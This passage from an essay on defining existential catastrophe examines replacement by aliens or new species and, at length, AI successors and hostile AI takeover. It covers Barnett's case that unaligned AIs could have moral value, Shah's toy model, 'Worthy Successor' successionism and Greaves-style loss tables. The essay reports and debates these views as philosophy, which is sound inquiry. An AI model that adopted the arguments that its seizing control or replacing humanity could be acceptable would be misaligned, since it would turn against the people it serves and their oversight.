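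This dispute affects the chance of a second intelligent species on Earth as well as the chance of aliens. If animals survived us, life and complex cells wouldn't have to evolve again, so a successor would need only the last step. If that step has a constant chance of happening each year and the Earth has a billion years left, the chance of a successor is about 10% if the step takes ten billion years on average, and 86% if it takes half a billion. In the view of Mills and colleagues, the oxygen is already there and our disappearance might even reopen the niche. If they are right, Aird's first reason is much weaker, at least for disasters that spare other animals.

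### How much the stakes fall

Riché gives the highest estimate of replacement in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*. Using earlier models of how civilisations arise and spread, he calculates that other civilisations would eventually take 84% of the resources humanity would have used, or 64% on a more conservative model.

These figures depend on an unusual assumption about rational choice. Riché applies evidential decision theory so that the choices of exact copies of us elsewhere in a vast universe count as part of what is at stake in ours. Up to a point, universes with more civilisations contain more of these copies, so these universes get more weight. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of our own choice, which matters most where we are alone and nobody would replace us. On this theory, Riché finds that the claim of widespread replacement is mostly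 wrong. His figures leave out a successor species on Earth, which would raise them, and the decay of resources before anyone uses them, which would lower them.

A commenter on the 2020 post assumed that a new species of moral agents would evolve about every 500 million years, and on that basis lowered Ord's estimate of existential risk over the next century from 16% to between 9.8% and 12%. The commenter had spent a couple of minutes on the calculation and warned against taking it seriously.

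Even if Riché's 84% is right and the replacements are as good as we are, the remaining 16% of the future would be enormous. Anyone who thought preventing extinction mattered more than most present-day causes because of the far future would probably still think so, and in that sense Aird's practical claim holds. The claim is weaker when preventing extinction competes with other ways of improving the far future. Charlie Guthmann, replying to Kiely, noted that if these options are close in value, a tenfold cut in the value of preventing extinction could determine which is better. Riché draws a similar conclusion. If other civilisations would do about as well as ours, preventing extinction loses 84% of its importance relative to ensuring that humanity has good values if it settles space.

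## How AI successors and AI takeover are judged

Aird's post never discusses AI, but its definitions matter a great deal for the case where an AI takes humanity's place. Bostrom, Ord and Aird each comment on parts of this case elsewhere. Any judgment beyond those comments has to be inferred from the wording of the definitions.

If people willingly hand the future over to conscious AIs that can respond to moral reasons, and the AIs flourish while the last humans die of old age, this is not a catastrophe under any of the three wordings. Bostrom's wording refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which has survived with good prospects, and Ord asks readers to count new moral agents that come from us as "humanity". Aird might not even call it extinction, because his companion piece for Convergence Analysis makes an exception for a "descendant" that "we'd be happy to be replaced by". His examples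 are whole brain emulations (human brains copied into software) and a slightly different species that we evolve into. Both are much closer to us than an AI designed from scratch, but his definition doesn't rule out such an AI.

Bostrom and Ord both see an existential catastrophe if the machines that replace humanity feel nothing. Bostrom's 2013 paper treats this case as a flawed realisation, in which the future might be very wealthy but have nobody to enjoy the wealth. Ord counts it among his desired dystopias. But Greaves writes that non-sentient AI could replace humanity without an existential catastrophe if it went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. This seems right, since the feelings of whoever is in charge are only a small part of what a future contains.

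The hardest case is a hostile takeover, in which conscious AIs seize control and kill everyone. Unless "life" has to be biological, Earth-originating intelligent life would survive this, because the AIs are themselves intelligent and come from Earth. Bostrom's 2002 paper has the same problem. He defines "bangs" as the sudden extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, but his examples include a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind and would itself still exist. On his 2013 wording, the takeover is an existential catastrophe only if it destroys the potential for desirable development. If the AIs went on to do wonderful things, it would not be one, even though they had killed billions of people.

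Ord regards AI takeover as an existential risk. In *The Precipice*, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI that isn't trying to do what people want) at about one in ten over the next century. But if the AIs can respond to moral reasons, then by his own instruction they are part of "humanity", and their potential counts as ours. If they committed mass murder, that would be evidence against their moral agency, but not proof, since human moral agents have committed it too.

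Aird's two posts have different implications here. The definition in the main post treats the AIs as "descendants" and counts whatever value they create. Under the footnote in the companion piece, a replacement we would *not* be happy with is presumably extinction, and therefore an existential catastrophe. The two posts agree only if "happy to be replaced by" refers to how good the successors are, not how they came to power.

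Finally, the AIs might take over and leave humans alive. Under all three wordings, whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends mostly on what the AIs do, and human survival has little effect. If they keep people comfortable on Earth but fill the rest of the galaxy with something worthless, almost all the potential is lost, whereas most of it may remain if they build a valuable civilisation there.

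On 29 November 2021, Aird commented on a forum question by Linch (2021), *How would you define "existential risk?"*, and compared Ord's definition to a "pointer" to whatever moral theories we find credible. He wrote that the definition deliberately leaves open whether a future with only strange but in some sense "happy" digital minds would be an existential catastrophe, or whether *failing* to reach such a future would be. Someone who thinks digital minds could live far better than we do might therefore see permanent human control as the catastrophe.

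Another forum user drew on Aird's post in a discussion about whether happier, more peaceful aliens should take precedence over humans. This user expected longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, to care about the flourishing of moral agents in general. But they were less certain that people worried about existential risk would be happy to let AI take over and humans die out. Aird's definition doesn't commit such people to welcoming that outcome, since it concerns only whose achievements count.

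### A debate that depended on a footnote

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on whether extra effort should go into reducing the chance of "our extinction" or into improving the futures where we survive. A footnote defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life, on the grounds that most of the value in expected futures probably lies in worlds with flourishing digital minds.

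In the written discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Fin Moorhouse (posting as finm) pointed out that the footnote counts the survival of AI as non-extinction. He therefore put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, thought that AI successors would probably neither count as life nor matter morally. He put the chance that misaligned superintelligence wipes out the biosphere this century at about 90% unless the world enforces a moratorium. Much of the gap between their estimates comes from whether AI counts as a survivor, though they may well also disagree about how dangerous AI is.

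Voters had the same trouble. One ignored the footnote, writing in the *Discussion Thread* that it completely changed the meaning of the statement. Owen Cotton-Barratt followed it, and so classed nearly all work on existential risk from AI as improving futures where "we" survive, "even if all the humans die". Toby Tremlett, who ran the event, considered counting worlds with morally valuable digital minds as survival, and worlds where an AI without consciousness had replaced humans as extinction. One participant objected that people who don't believe in objective moral facts might never agree on what counted as extinction, and asked what would follow if one small component of the AI had a little moral value.

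Torres's "population that we care about" had the same problem. Aird's phrase would have helped voters only slightly, because an AI that humans build is both a "descendant" and Earth-originating. His wording excludes the raccoons, but he never meant it to distinguish good machines from bad ones.

### Replacement and the empty universe

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, stressed that an AI that killed everyone would still be around afterwards, whereas nothing would take our place after an asteroid killed everyone, at least for a very long time. He made this point in a February 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), his running thread on the forum. The familiar case for preventing extinction relies on the vast future that would otherwise be lost. Barnett argued that applying this case to AI requires further assumptions about why the AI's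 future would be worth less than ours.

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he argued that these assumptions are weaker than people think. He took the standpoint of total utilitarianism, under which the best future has the greatest total wellbeing, no matter whose it is. Unaligned AIs could well be conscious. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, and our last common ancestor with them was a primitive flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. Leading theories also explain consciousness in terms of kinds of information processing that machines could also do.

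Strange goals wouldn't make the AIs worthless either. Barnett sees a person's wish for a luxury watch as no nobler than an AI's wish for a paperclip, and satisfying either might feel good. AI developers also train their systems largely on human writing, so an AI may pick up many of our moral concepts even if it doesn't share our exact preferences. And humans set a low standard for comparison, since few of them are utilitarians and most of the animals they bring into existence are for eating. Barnett concluded that aligning AI with human preferences might be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian. He still supports alignment work because it protects people who are alive now.

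Barnett's point about asteroids is correct, and Aird's definition supports it, because AI is a "descendant" and asteroids leave none. But this doesn't settle how much an AI future would be worth. In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, disagreed with Barnett about where the value would come from. He expects nearly all of it to come from beings that deliberately try to create good lives, and very little from lives that arise as a side effect of economic production. Even if only 10% of people (weighted by wealth) cared about using vast amounts of computing power well, they might buy it cheaply while everyone else competed for land on Earth and other status goods.

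Barnett answered that happiness is worth just as much when somebody creates it for selfish reasons. Greenblatt agreed that the motive doesn't matter in itself, but thought selfish beings would create far fewer lives. He also warned that two parties could both maximise "good experiences" but mean different things by the phrase. By one party's standards, the other might then get a hundredth as much value, or less, from the same computing power.

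Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, put a related objection as a toy model. Imagine a million possible values that are compatible with human moral concepts. Humanity holds a random 1,000 of them, including Shah's own, and an aligned AI gives each of these equal weight, so Shah's values get 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds a different random selection of n values. The chance that it includes Shah's is n/1,000,000, and if it does, their weight is 1/n. Their expected weight is

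n/1,000,000 × 1/n = 1/1,000,000

Shah should expect a thousand times more from an aligned AI than from an unaligned one, whether the AI has ten values or a hundred thousand, because the number of values cancels out of the comparison.

The model shows why anyone with values should dislike redrawing them from scratch. But the factor of a thousand comes entirely from the assumption that the AI's values are a random draw, which Barnett disputes. Suppose the unaligned AI also has 1,000 values, and gets half of them from humanity's thousand by training on human writing. Shah's values then have a one-in-two chance of being among them and an expected weight of 1/2,000, so the aligned AI is still better, but only by a factor of two.

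Barnett also asked why the argument didn't apply to our grandchildren, whose values we don't know either. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Shah replied that he would share much more background with future humans than with an unaligned AI, and that pleasure, pain and empathy help explain why some people become utilitarians. Barnett thought AIs would probably feel pleasure and pain too. They still disagreed about what training does to an AI's values, which the definition of existential catastrophe can't settle.

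### Which successors would be good

Christiano asked in 2018 which unaligned AIs would be good successors, and called this his best guess for the most important question in moral philosophy at the time. He was wary of the common feeling that AI "descendants" deserve our goodwill no matter what they do with the universe. In a passage that *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes, he suspects that people who feel this way are thinking of AIs as children. He writes that it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations and imagine an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit.

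Christiano thought a good unaligned successor was possible. In a thought experiment that he called implausible, researchers simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and hand over control. They would be unaligned, since nobody had designed them to do what we want, but they might deserve the future about as much as we do. Christiano regarded such a successor as a fallback. He strongly preferred aligned AI if people could build it, because it would let them think longer and choose a successor later.

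Others have since argued for replacement more openly. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the event at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a newsletter version of the article, includes Faggella's reply that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

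The reply shows that Aird's footnote doesn't specify who "we" are. The people in that room might be happy for an AI to replace them, but nearly everyone outside it would not be. If "we" means everyone alive, the exception may never apply, and if it means whoever has reflected most carefully, people on each side will claim that they have.

Critics have attacked the idea in several ways. Vox's article calls for a new humanism before the "AI successionists" win. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) argues that AI's progress and dangers are painful to think about, and that an ideology presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable takes that pain away. This explanation may well be true of some believers, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. It would also explain a comforting belief that AI will always remain a tool.

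*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* makes an argument that is more troubling for opponents of replacement. Some of them prefer not to say what makes a future valuable, and hold that all desires are equally valid and everyone should pursue their own. But AI researchers want powerful AI, and the AI may then want the universe. If both get what they want, succession happens anyway, perhaps without violating anybody's property rights. Anyone who does name a source of value, such as happiness, has to consider that an AI might produce more of it than humans would.

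The philosopher Robert Adams suggests a different kind of answer in a passage that Bostrom quotes in his 2013 paper. Adams sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes artistic traditions, the pursuit of justice and knowledge, and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Continuity with the past matters to this project, just as it matters to a person that the parts of their life fit together. Adams writes that we owe "some loyalty to this project of the human future", and that beings from another planet would also owe it respect if they understood it.

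Barnett calls the wish to preserve the human species, over and above the individuals in it, "human species preservationism", and rejects it as speciesist. Adams's view isn't open to quite the same charge, since a project can have members of more than one species. That view would count heavily against AIs that killed us and started afresh, but it might not count against AIs that we raised in our traditions and that wanted to continue them.

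### How much a takeover would lose

Greaves measures a loss against what humanity's extinction would cost, so a takeover can be better or worse by degrees. Let S be the expected value of the future with humanity in control, A its value after an AI takeover, and E its value after immediate, painless extinction. The share of humanity's future that the takeover destroys is

(S − A) / (S − E)

Let S be 100 again and E be 6, because newcomers have a one-in-ten chance of creating a future worth 60. The values of A are also invented.

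| What the AIs do with the future | A | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Better than humanity would have done | 150 | minus 53% |
| Almost as well | 95 | 5% |
| About half as well | 53 | 50% |
| Nothing of value | 0 | 106% |
| More harm than good | minus 20 | 128% |

With a threshold of 50%, the takeover becomes an existential catastrophe once A falls below 53, and with a threshold of 90%, once A falls below about 15. In the top row, the takeover is a gain. Greaves reports that someone has suggested the name "existential eucatastrophe" for events that are as good as existential catastrophes are bad.

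A worthless AI civilisation would be slightly worse than extinction because the AI would hold resources that raccoons or aliens might have used. A commenter on Christiano's essay similarly concluded that if valuable alien life could arise in the part of the universe we can reach, an expansionist AI with no moral value would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed us all.

The answer depends on whether the AIs, or the beings they create, would be conscious. Suppose there is a 70% chance of this, and the future is worth 90 if they are and nothing if they aren't. A is then 63 and the loss is 39%, which is below both thresholds. The AIs' values can matter even more, so two people who agree about machine consciousness could still disagree about whether the takeover was a catastrophe. If conscious AIs would pursue things worth a hundredth of what humanity would have achieved, as Greenblatt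 fears, A drops to 0.7 and the loss is 106%.

Humanity's own prospects also affect the result. If humans would spend the future on private consumption and something like factory farming, S might be 60 instead of 100. An AI future worth 53 would then destroy 13% of humanity's future instead of half. William Kiely, replying to Linch's question, disliked tests that compare a future with the best possible one. If an AI used the universe inefficiently but still filled it with amazing minds, he would not say an existential catastrophe had occurred, even if the result fell far below 1% of the optimum. Greaves instead compares a future with what humanity could expect to achieve, which may be much lower than the optimum. Her measure would still count Kiely's future as a catastrophe if humanity could have expected to do vastly better.

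Human continuity might also matter in itself. A total utilitarian would give it no weight, but for someone who shares Adams's loyalty, it might account for half of the 100. If a takeover broke that continuity but everything else went well, the future would then be worth 50. That is a loss of 53%, just enough to count as an existential catastrophe at the lower threshold.
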